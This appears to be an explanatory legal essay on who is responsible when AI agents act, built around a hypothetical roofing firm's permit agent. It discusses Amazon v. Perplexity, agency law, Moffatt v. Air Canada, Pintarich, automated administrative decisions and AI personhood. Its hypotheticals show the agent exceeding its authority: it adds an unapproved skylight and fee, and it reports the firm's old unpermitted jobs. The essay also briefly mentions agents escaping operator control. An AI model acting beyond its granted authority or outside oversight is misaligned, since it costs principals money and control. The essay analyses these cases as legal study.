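Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents that do what their operators intend, including those that make mistakes such as getting the number of boards wrong. For an agent that has escaped its operator's control, records that the agent can't alter are more useful, as long as the operator checks them and tells the people affected. Hugging Face had a security team that could compare its findings with OpenAI's within a day, but a small permit office might have nothing to compare until the operator called.

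## Whose act is it in law when an agent acts?

Suppose the city's logs and the software company's records agree that the roofing firm's agent sent a request. The firm accepts this but says it never told the agent to send one. Better records won't settle the argument, because the two sides now disagree about the law. They may also be arguing about different things, since "whose act was it?" can mean any of three legal questions:

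1. Who accessed the city's computers? Laws against hacking usually decide this.
2. Does the agent's agreement bind the firm? This depends on the law of contracts and on older rules about people who act for others.
3. Who pays for a mistake? The answer may come from contracts, negligence law or a statute.

For a single request, a court might find that the software company accessed the city's website, that the roofing firm owes the fee, and that the software company must reimburse the firm for part of the fee.

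### Who accessed the website?

The leading American case on access began as a dispute about identification. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, although Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused in August 2025 to change this, so Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

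Giving a browser's name is by itself weak evidence of deceit, since honest agents often do it too. The new version of Comet is much stronger evidence, if Amazon's account is right. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent header that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Perplexity therefore had an obvious reason not to identify its agent.

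Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The blog Educated Guesswork separates the complaint into three concerns: that security flaws in Comet could harm its users, that customers miss out on Amazon's personalised shopping experience, and that Comet advertises itself as Chrome. Perplexity answered that Amazon was protecting its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes the company as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

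On 9 March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon hadn't authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, would have courts start by presuming that such access is authorized. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold a week later during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

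On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". But that didn't settle the case, because the statutory definition of "whoever" includes companies. Either the customer or Perplexity could have been the one who used the tool to access Amazon's computers.

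The judges chose the customer because of how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the system in enough detail to set out its steps:

1. A customer asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
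4. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
5. The customer's browser follows the instructions and sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court read "access" as entering a computer system, and held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't count.

That reasoning is less convincing for the Californian law, which also covers a person who causes access. Perplexity's instructions arguably caused each click after the first. The judges still treated the customer as the person responsible under both laws. EFF, a digital rights group whose technical description the court adopted, agrees that Perplexity didn't have the kind of control that would make the access its own.

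The facts of this case fall between those of two earlier ones. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a company was liable after its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the court didn't treat this as access. Comet's assistant is more active than that extension, but neither developer's servers connected to the website's.

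Ropes & Gray report that the court also thought Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose customers to prosecution just for using an AI-assisted browser. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and when a criminal law is unclear, courts prefer the reading that punishes less. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its complaint that the assistant might not choose the best price.

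### How much the Comet ruling settles

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon would probably lose its two hacking claims on the evidence so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result could be different for an assistant that acts more independently, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly.

The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which could still matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won the CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit, but LinkedIn later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

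If customers are the ones accessing Amazon, they might also be the ones breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He asks whether Amazon could sue users, and warns that people might have to check for permission before visiting any website. The ruling protects Perplexity from two claims, but it may have moved some of the risk to users who have never read Amazon's terms.

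The case has continued since August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Amazon asks the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit leaves the August ruling in place |
| By 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |
| 20 November | The district judge hears Perplexity's request to dismiss it |
| By 1 December | The judge removes some claims but lets those about iPhones and iPads proceed |

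The amended complaint challenges the facts behind the ruling. Amazon says that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At the November hearing, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee who personally enters Amazon's systems can't say that a customer did it. The surviving claims, reported on 1 December and not yet proved, concern Apple's mobile devices (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the mobile assistant contacts Amazon by a different route, the August reasoning might not apply to it.

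The roofer's agent runs on the software company's servers and contacts the city directly, an arrangement the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. The software company therefore couldn't rely on the ruling to show that the office manager was the one who accessed the city's website. This wouldn't matter if the city allowed agents, because the CFAA forbids only unauthorized access. If the city had told the company to stay off the site, a signed request would be good evidence that the company's machines accessed it again anyway.

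The ruling also gives developers an incentive to run agents through the customer's own computer, because doing so lowers their risk under the CFAA. The agent's requests are then harder to tell apart from the customer's. Congress could change this incentive. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, that would create a federal framework for agents that serve consumers.

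### Does the agent's agreement bind the firm?

A customer can access a website without agreeing to buy anything. For agreements, courts start with rules developed long before computers for employees, brokers and others who act on someone else's behalf. Lawyers also call such a person an agent, but "representative" is clearer here.

Suppose the roofing firm sends an employee, Luis, to the permit office. Under American law, what he agrees to there can bind the firm in three main ways. The definitions come from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow.

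Luis has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the firm has told him, that it wants him to do it. If the office manager asks him to amend permit 4417 and pay up to $120, he has actual authority to do that. He probably also has authority to take the small steps the job requires, such as signing the city's form.

Apparent authority depends on what the city reasonably believes because of something the firm did, so a stranger can't acquire it just by saying that the firm sent him. Suppose the firm wrote to the city last year that Luis handles its permits, and he now agrees to a $420 fee. The office manager's $120 limit was private and the city had no reason to suspect it, so the firm owes the $420, although it can complain to Luis.

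If Luis had no authority of either kind, the firm can still adopt what he did afterwards, by saying so or by acting as if it agreed. This is called ratification. Somebody at the firm has to know the important facts first, and the firm can't accept the useful part of a transaction and reject the rest.

These rules don't fit software exactly, because the *Restatement* says a computer program can't be a representative. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's overview, also predicts that courts won't treat AI agents as independent legal actors, since they can't pay damages or appear in court. On this view, a request from a company's AI agent is the company's own act, just as a letter from its office printer would be.

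The two views may differ less in practice than they seem. If Luis exceeds his authority, the firm is responsible when the city reasonably relied on something the firm did. If a printer sends the wrong letter, the firm is usually responsible when a reasonable reader would think the firm meant to send it. In both cases, the city has a weak claim if it knew something had gone wrong.

A human who claims authority he doesn't have can usually be made to pay the other side's losses, because the law treats the claim as a promise that he has it. But software can't pay, so the city would have to recover its losses from the firm or the software company. The software company is a person in law and might have acted as the firm's representative, although its contract may state that it did not.

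In a law review article, Kolt (2026) uses agency law, the law of representatives, to identify problems with AI agents, including how much discretion to give them and whether they are loyal. He warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. This is a good reason not to assume that old rules solve the problem just because they give an answer.

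### What the statutes on electronic agents add

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, deals with part of this. Every US state except New York has enacted some form of it. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. The definition was written for much simpler programs, but the roofer's agent fits it.

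Under UETA, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human or with another electronic agent, and two agents can do so even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. A record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. According to the drafters' comments, this includes acts by the person's electronic agent. The other side may prove that the record was the person's act "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works.

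The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which also applies in New York. A contract doesn't lose its legal effect just because an electronic agent helped form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would owe the obligation. The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, so the older rules still govern that question.

UETA also lets people undo some of their own errors, but not their software's. If the office manager mistakenly typed 14 boards into an automated form that gave her no chance to correct the number, she might be able to undo it by telling the city promptly and meeting a few other conditions. If her agent typed 14, she couldn't use this rule, because the mistake wasn't an individual's. When the agent borrows her login, the city can't tell which of them typed the number, and that missing evidence could change the result.

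In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under its rules, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action belongs to. Without such an agreement, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. For permit 4417, that is most naturally the roofing firm, since the software company provides the agent but has no interest of its own in the permit.

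An unexpected action still belongs to the firm under the model law. However, a further provision can stop the other side from relying on it if two things are true:

- The firm couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

Suppose the firm's agent is meant to order 40 boards from a timber supplier for one small roof. If it orders 14, the order looks ordinary, so the firm would have to accept the 14. An order for 40,000 should make the supplier suspicious, and the firm could probably refuse the boards if the firm also had no reason to expect such an order.

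The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar case in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a technical failure, two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform's operator reversed the trades. Most of the judges held that it had no right to. They looked at what the programmer on the winning side knew when he wrote his program, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake he knew the other side would make.

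This test works reasonably well for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody at the software company decided in advance how it would respond to this form.

### When the agent asks for more than the firm allowed

The office manager allows the agent to change the number of boards on permit 4417 and pay up to $120. While reading the foreman's messages, the agent finds a complaint about a cracked skylight. It adds a new skylight to the amendment, which raises the fee to $420, and the city approves the request. The firm then refuses to pay the extra $300.

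The result may depend on what the agent sent with its request:

| Evidence the city received | What the city could reasonably believe | Does the firm probably owe the extra $300? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a claim to act for the firm | Very little, because anyone could claim this | Doubtful, unless other evidence supports the claim |
| The office manager's login | The office manager made the request | Yes |
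| A token that allows amendments and fee payments without limits | The agent had authority for the whole request | Yes |
| A token limited to the boards and $120 | The agent had exceeded its authority | No, unless the firm later accepts the change |

These conclusions come from general rules, not decided cases. A permit is a public body's decision rather than an ordinary contract, so the city's regulations could change the answer. The reasoning fits an order placed with the timber supplier more closely.

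The example token from the city's login server belongs in the third row. The office manager approved its list of permissions, which doesn't include the $120 limit.

A private limit may still stop the agent from sending the request, if the software company enforces it. But if that control fails and the city has seen only the unlimited token, the firm can't rely on the limit against the city. The firm might have a claim against the software company for letting the request through.

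A checkable credential helps the firm most in the fourth row. The city can see that the request exceeds the agent's authority, so it can't reasonably believe otherwise. Calling the agent a tool probably doesn't help the city either, because the city has been told what the firm intends. The city would have difficulty arguing that its server never read the limit, since the server was supposed to check the token before accepting the request.

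A credential can protect the city as well. If the firm signed a delegation for a new skylight and a fee of up to $500, and later denied agreeing to it, the city could use the signature as evidence. The signature isn't conclusive, because a thief may have used the firm's key or an employee may have signed without authority. In either case, the two sides would then argue about whether the firm's own conduct had misled the city.

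The firm could also lose a good defence by ratifying the request. If the office manager learns about the skylight, says nothing and tells the crew to install it under the amended permit, the city can argue that she accepted the whole change. She would be safer telling the city immediately that the firm wanted only the boards. An automatic receipt in a mailbox that nobody reads is weaker evidence of acceptance, because ratification requires knowledge of the important facts.

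Cancelling the agent's authority raises a similar question of notice. Suppose the office manager cancels it at 9.42 but the token works until 9.50. If she cancelled on the city's website, she has told the city, and a delay inside its own systems is a poor excuse for accepting a request at 9.45. If she told only the software company, a timber supplier that accepted an order at 9.45 might still be able to hold the firm to it, because apparent authority can last until the other side has reason to know that actual authority has ended. The supplier would have a weaker case if it could easily have checked the token's current status but didn't.

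A request for 14 boards is within the token's limits, and the city had no reason to suspect that the crew needed 40. The firm would therefore have to pay to correct the permit, even if it cannot recover the money from anyone else.

### Who pays for a mistake?

The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't give these reductions after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

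Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told customers, just as it was for the information on its web pages.

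The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't need to decide whether the airline had authorized the chatbot to offer refunds. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the information accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

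People often cite the decision for more than it can support. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also gave bad advice on behalf of the company that ran it, whereas the roofer's agent acts for a customer of the company that runs it. *Moffatt* is good evidence that a business can't blame its own chatbot as if it were a separate party, but it doesn't show how to divide a loss among the roofing firm, the software company and the AI laboratory.

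Courts have had few chances to decide that. In its August opinion, the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for agents like Comet's assistant. A US case against the software company Workday is closer to the roofer's supplier's situation. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the case claims that Workday's technology discriminated against a job applicant by race, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge let part of it proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as a representative of the employers who used its software to screen applicants. Because that theory treats the supplier as the representative, it doesn't require treating the software as one. But it arose under employment law and may not extend to an incorrect building permit.

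A Californian statute prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). The software company therefore couldn't escape a claim in California just by saying that the agent chose the number 14 itself. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that the foreman's illegible message caused the mistake. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that similarly argues that an agent's autonomy shouldn't by itself leave nobody responsible.

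The city would probably charge the roofing firm, as holder of the incorrect permit, for the second inspection. Suppose this costs $150. The firm could ask the software company to repay it, but their contract might limit the company's liability to one month's subscription, say $40. If a court enforced that limit, the firm would be left paying $110. The firm's connection to the laboratory is less direct, because the laboratory's contract is with the software company. Frankfurt Kurnit also lists product liability as a possible basis for claims, but in most American states it is a poor way to recover a purely financial loss like this one.

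Responsibility for the unauthorized skylight could be divided differently. If the token showed the $120 limit and the city charged $420 anyway, the firm has a good argument for getting $300 back from the city. If the city saw only an unlimited token, the firm probably has to pay the city and make a claim against the software company. The firm could support that claim with a signed copy of the original limit and a log showing that the company's system received the limit before the agent sent the request.

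## When is authority held by a machine legitimate?

Suppose the city also has an agent, which issues documents for the permit office. A clerk signs a delegation authorizing this agent to waive inspections on small roofing jobs, and the agent sends the roofing firm a signed waiver for permit 4417. The firm's software checks everything it can and finds that the city's certificate is genuine, the clerk's signature matches her public key, the scope includes waivers, and nobody has revoked the grant. But under the city's building code, only the chief building inspector may waive an inspection. The clerk never had that power, so she couldn't pass it to the agent, and the firm still needs an inspection.

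A credential is valid if its signatures, dates and scope pass the checks, whereas authority is legitimate if whoever granted it had the power to do so and did so in a way that gives other people good reason to accept the results. The tokens in South and colleagues' framework show that the principal signed a grant, but the principal may not have had the power to make it. Their claim that a third party could confirm that an agent "is indeed authorized" to act for its principal is therefore too strong.

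Blackburn and colleagues get closer by having each organisation keep a versioned record of who may act, in which role and within what limits. If the city published such a record, the firm's software could confirm that clerks can't waive inspections. But somebody at the city has to translate the building code into the record correctly. A chain of such records eventually ends at a statute, a deed or a company's founding documents, which people have to interpret.

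If a private company's clerk had made this mistake, apparent authority might have protected the firm. American courts are much less willing to apply that rule to public bodies, because an official could then use powers the legislature had withheld. In *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's local representatives told some farmers that it would cover their reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the insurer didn't have to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

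### What a machine can get from its principal

Blackburn and colleagues call an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it". On this derivative view, a machine holds only the authority that its principal could exercise, has knowingly granted and can take back. The roofer's agent clearly meets these conditions when it amends permit 4417 for 40 boards. The firm could have filed the amendment itself, the office manager approved it, and she can cancel the agent's access this afternoon.

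Broad grants of authority are harder to judge. Suppose the office manager tells the agent, "Handle our permits this year." In May it discovers that the city is offering reduced fines to contractors who report old jobs done without a permit, and it reports three of the firm's. The firm could have reported them itself, but the office manager never imagined that the agent would, so it is hard to say that she knowingly gave it the authority to do so.

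A reasonable test of "knowingly" is whether the principal understands what kinds of decisions she is handing over and how badly they could turn out. Requiring her to foresee every decision would rule out most human delegation too, since managers hire people partly to avoid having to think of everything. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many US states have adopted, works roughly this way. A general grant covers ordinary business, but the representative may make gifts, change who receives a life insurance payment or pass the authority to somebody else only if the document expressly allows it. A similar rule for agents could require express permission to admit wrongdoing. The office manager would then have to think about a short list of serious acts instead of everything an agent might do in a year.

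A list like that works less well for an autonomous agent than for a person. A human representative who reaches a gap in his instructions is supposed to consider what the principal would want, and he owes her a duty of loyalty. An autonomous agent can't owe her any legal duty, even if it guesses her wishes correctly.

The firm may also change while the words of the grant stay the same. South and colleagues call this contextual drift. If the firm starts installing solar panels in September, the token will still be valid, but "our permits" will now include electrical permits, which the office manager wasn't thinking about in January. An expiry date would make her look at the grant again, although approval fatigue may lead her to renew it without much thought.

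Even among people, the principal can't always revoke authority. A durable power of attorney continues after the principal loses the mental capacity to cancel it, which is why people set one up. Courts accept this because the principal agreed to it in advance and a judge can remove a representative who abuses the power. So the derivative view is probably too strict in requiring that the principal always be able to take the authority back, but somebody should be able to. If the software company lost control of a running agent, the agent would fail even this weaker test.

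The derivative view can also be too permissive. Suppose any resident may object to a building application, and one resident's agent objects to all 3,000 that the city receives this year. She could lawfully have made each objection herself, and she knowingly told the agent to make them. The city designed its procedure expecting each objection to take somebody an evening, and the agent has removed that effort. The city could fix this with a fee or a limit per resident, but checking her delegation more carefully wouldn't help.

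### Acts that nobody can delegate

Some acts count only if the right person performs them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* provides that when an act isn't delegable, somebody else's performance doesn't count as the principal's, so even a genuine signed delegation makes no difference.

Voting is the usual example, but countries differ on whether one person may vote on another's behalf. Germany's federal election law forbids anyone to vote as another person's representative. Britain lets a voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be a person and can act for no more than four people. The limit stops one person from collecting many votes, and a company whose agents voted on behalf of a million customers would control far more. Secrecy is another reason not to let agents vote. A voter in a booth can't prove how she voted, so a buyer of votes can't check what he has paid for, but an agent's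 signed log would give him proof.

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 suggests a further reason. When somebody can no longer decide for herself, others may be able to sell her house or consent to surgery for her, but nobody may vote or consent to marriage on her behalf. A house sale can serve her interests whoever arranges it, but a marriage is only a marriage if she consents to it herself.

A sworn statement depends on the witness knowing what she swears to and risking prison if she lies. Her representative didn't see what she saw, and punishing him for her lie would make little sense. If the city's amendment form includes a declaration under penalty of perjury that the old boards were rotten, the agent can fill in the text, but someone who knows about the boards, such as the foreman, should sign it. If the agent ticks the box while using the office manager's login, the city records a declaration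 that no person made.

A more capable agent wouldn't change any of this, because none of these reasons depends on how well the representative does the job.

### Was the tax office's letter a decision?

Public officials also act with power given to them by others. When a statute gives an official a choice, she must generally make it herself or delegate it only as the statute permits. If a computer produced the result, a court may therefore have to determine whether any official made the choice.

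In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest that he had asked the office to waive. An officer named Ian Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. It offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out, and later couldn't explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich gave a copy to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him it had sent the letter in error, and agreed to waive only a small part of the interest.

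AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Pintarich argued the later refusal was invalid because the letter had already used up the power to decide his request. He lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought he had read the letter correctly, but the majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Celantano had the power to waive the interest, unlike the city's clerk, who acted without the power to do so. But he had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly thought he couldn't waive more than A$75,000.

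Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano was doing the job the tax office had given him. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without reading. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown such letters by explaining what they had been thinking. He also doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, given how much agencies now automate.

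The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The institute's commentator found the distinction intellectually interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The ruling concerned only one section of Australian tax law. Other statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, expressly let a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. The judges also refused to let Pintarich add new arguments based on contract and estoppel (a rule that can hold someone to a statement others relied on), so they didn't rule out holding an agency to its letter on those grounds. Without a statute like the one on business names, a fully automated approval of permit 4417 might not be a decision at all under the majority's test. Kerr's test seems better suited to automated systems, because the recipient can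 judge how a letter looks but can't know what an official thought. But the majority's test does prevent a template error from giving away public money when nobody had considered doing so.

### Laws that let a machine decide

A legislature can avoid the problem by saying when an automated decision counts. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes. They have a margin of assessment when the law sets a vague standard, such as a candidate's suitability, and courts largely accept their judgement of whether it is met. The public broadcasting fee involves neither, and the provision in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter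 Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically.

Automation can still miss something unusual about a case. A bill published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, therefore combines the wording of section 35a with a duty to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic process would miss. German tax and social security law is looser and, according to *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024), allows full automation unless something about the case gives an official a reason to handle it.

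Two legislatures went further in 2026. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that Bavaria's parliament voted to let AI make discretionary decisions too. Austria, where every administrative decision had needed a person's approval, voted in September to allow fully automated ones, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, describes. The Austrian government's statement, APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), lists the safeguards. If the permit office were in one of these places, the rules would apply roughly like this:

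| Law | What a fully automated decision needs | Could a machine amend permit 4417? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Permission in a legal provision, and no discretion or margin of assessment | Only if a provision allowed it and the rules dictated the answer |
| Bavaria's 2026 law | AI may also exercise discretion, and people can still challenge the result in court | Probably, since the minister named simple building permits as a sensible early use |
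| Austria, section 18a | A regulation that names the area, documented tests, continuing checks, a label, and a way for officials to intervene | No, because the government says individual building permits are excluded |

The Bavarian minister argued that people make mistakes too, and that courts overturn some of their decisions. A Green opponent answered that officials should decide cases that need experience and tact, and a Social Democrat predicted a flood of lawsuits. The minister's point about accuracy is fair, but an official who exercises discretion can also explain her choice and answer for it, and a low error rate doesn't replace that.

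Austria relies heavily on objections to correct automated decisions. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that a recipient has two weeks to object, with or without reasons, and that the objection cancels the decision retroactively. A person then makes a new decision, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). This strongly protects anyone who notices a mistake in time. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, complained that the law doesn't settle who is responsible for errors. He also complained that an authority has two months to cancel a decision if it suspects an automated mistake, which is longer than the two weeks a recipient has to object.

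Germany's interior ministry has drafted a change to the federal act that would let each authority decide whether to automate. Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* reports exceptions for cases that require complex balancing or seriously affect fundamental rights, and for applicants who give good reasons for wanting a closer look. The cabinet was due to approve the draft on 2 December, but dpa-AFX's summary of what it adopted that day, *ROUNDUP/Behördenwirrwarr und Berichte* (2026), doesn't list it.

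The same draft would treat a permit as granted if the authority didn't answer within three months of receiving a complete application. The firm would then have its permit even though no official or machine had reached a conclusion. Official authority therefore doesn't always require somebody to think about the individual case, as long as people with the power to make the rule have decided what happens when nobody does.

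### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the position of the person affected. Article 22 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. It makes three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with that person.
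- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A provision of the kind section 35a requires could fall under the exception for national law if its safeguards were good enough. The article protects individuals, so a homeowner could rely on it but a roofing company couldn't.

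An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of an automatic process. The EU Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had calculated hers. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that its customers made the decisions, while it supplied the scores. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, even though the lender might claim not to know how the score worked.

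Suppose the city's agent recommends refusing a homeowner's application, and the clerk follows its recommendations 99 times in 100. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the recommendation could already be the decision, even though a human name appears on the letter. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, there was no decision because there was no human thought behind it. The Australian judges asked whether the tax office had exercised its power, while the European judges asked whether a person had protection against a machine's output. An automated refusal could therefore be unlawful under Article 22 and still fail the Australian majority's test for a decision.

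### An agent with nobody behind it

Suppose the permit office hears from an agent whose only principal, its owner, has died. Its server is paid up until next year, and it controls a private key and $9,000 in cryptocurrency, so it can still sign requests and pay fees. On the derivative view it has no authority, because nobody is left to grant any, and the money belongs to the owner's estate. Some legal scholars have asked whether the law could treat such an agent as a legal person, as it does a company.

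Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. To the objection that an AI couldn't pay for its mistakes, he answered that it could carry insurance. To the objection that a trustee needs judgement when something unexpected happens, he answered that this depends on how capable AI becomes. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Bayern argued that American company law might already offer a way:

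1. A person founds a limited liability company and is its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She leaves, and the agreement keeps the company going without members.

The company could then own property and make contracts with no human in charge. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and lawyers disagree about whether the agreement can override that. Even if it can, the company still gets its authority from a statute and from a founder who chose the program, although Bayern's method removes the person who could take that authority back.

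In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose letting future AI systems with goals of their own make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that an AI with no rights would have little to lose from fighting people, and that being able to trade and keep what it earned would give it a reason to cooperate. This argument depends on AI systems having lasting interests that property could serve, which the roofer's agent shows no sign of having.

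Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, accept that a legislature could make an AI a legal person but think it would be a mistake. People would use such AIs to avoid their own liabilities, and anyone the AI harmed might find that it had no money and that no human was responsible. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, adds that criminals would find companies without people especially useful, and that states and countries competing for company registrations would have little incentive to forbid them. In 2024, Utah banned its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

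The objection about liability is strong, but a law could partly answer it by requiring each artificial person to hold insurance or a minimum sum of money. That might be enough for a timber supplier that gets paid before it delivers. It would be less satisfactory for the permit office, which may need somebody to repair the roof in nine years and, if necessary, somebody to prosecute. Ordinary companies have directors and employees whom a court can order to act or send to prison.

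Legal personhood wouldn't give an agent any public power. A roofing firm, for example, is a legal person with its own money, but it can't waive its own inspection.

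## Who should vouch for agents, and what does that reveal about their users?

The permit office can check that a request came from the software company's domain. It still doesn't know whether a real company owns that domain, or whether the company's agents have caused trouble elsewhere. Several kinds of organisation could vouch for the company, and so could a public ledger. They differ in whom they turn away and in how they fail:

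| Who vouches | Whom it can refuse | Who can remove an entry | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain owner | Nobody, since it vouches only for itself | The owner, or the company that registered the domain | Sign requests as that one operator |
| Network company with an approved list | Anyone who fails the company's criteria | The company | Let bad bots in, or keep good ones out, on every site that uses the list |
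| Open registry | Anyone its manager rejects, though they can start their own | The manager | The same, on sites that use that registry |
| State | People and firms it doesn't recognise, including many foreigners | A public agency, usually under a statute | Create false identities that look official |
| Industry body | Issuers that fail its audits or don't join | The body, or an issuer it has approved | Approve a dishonest issuer |
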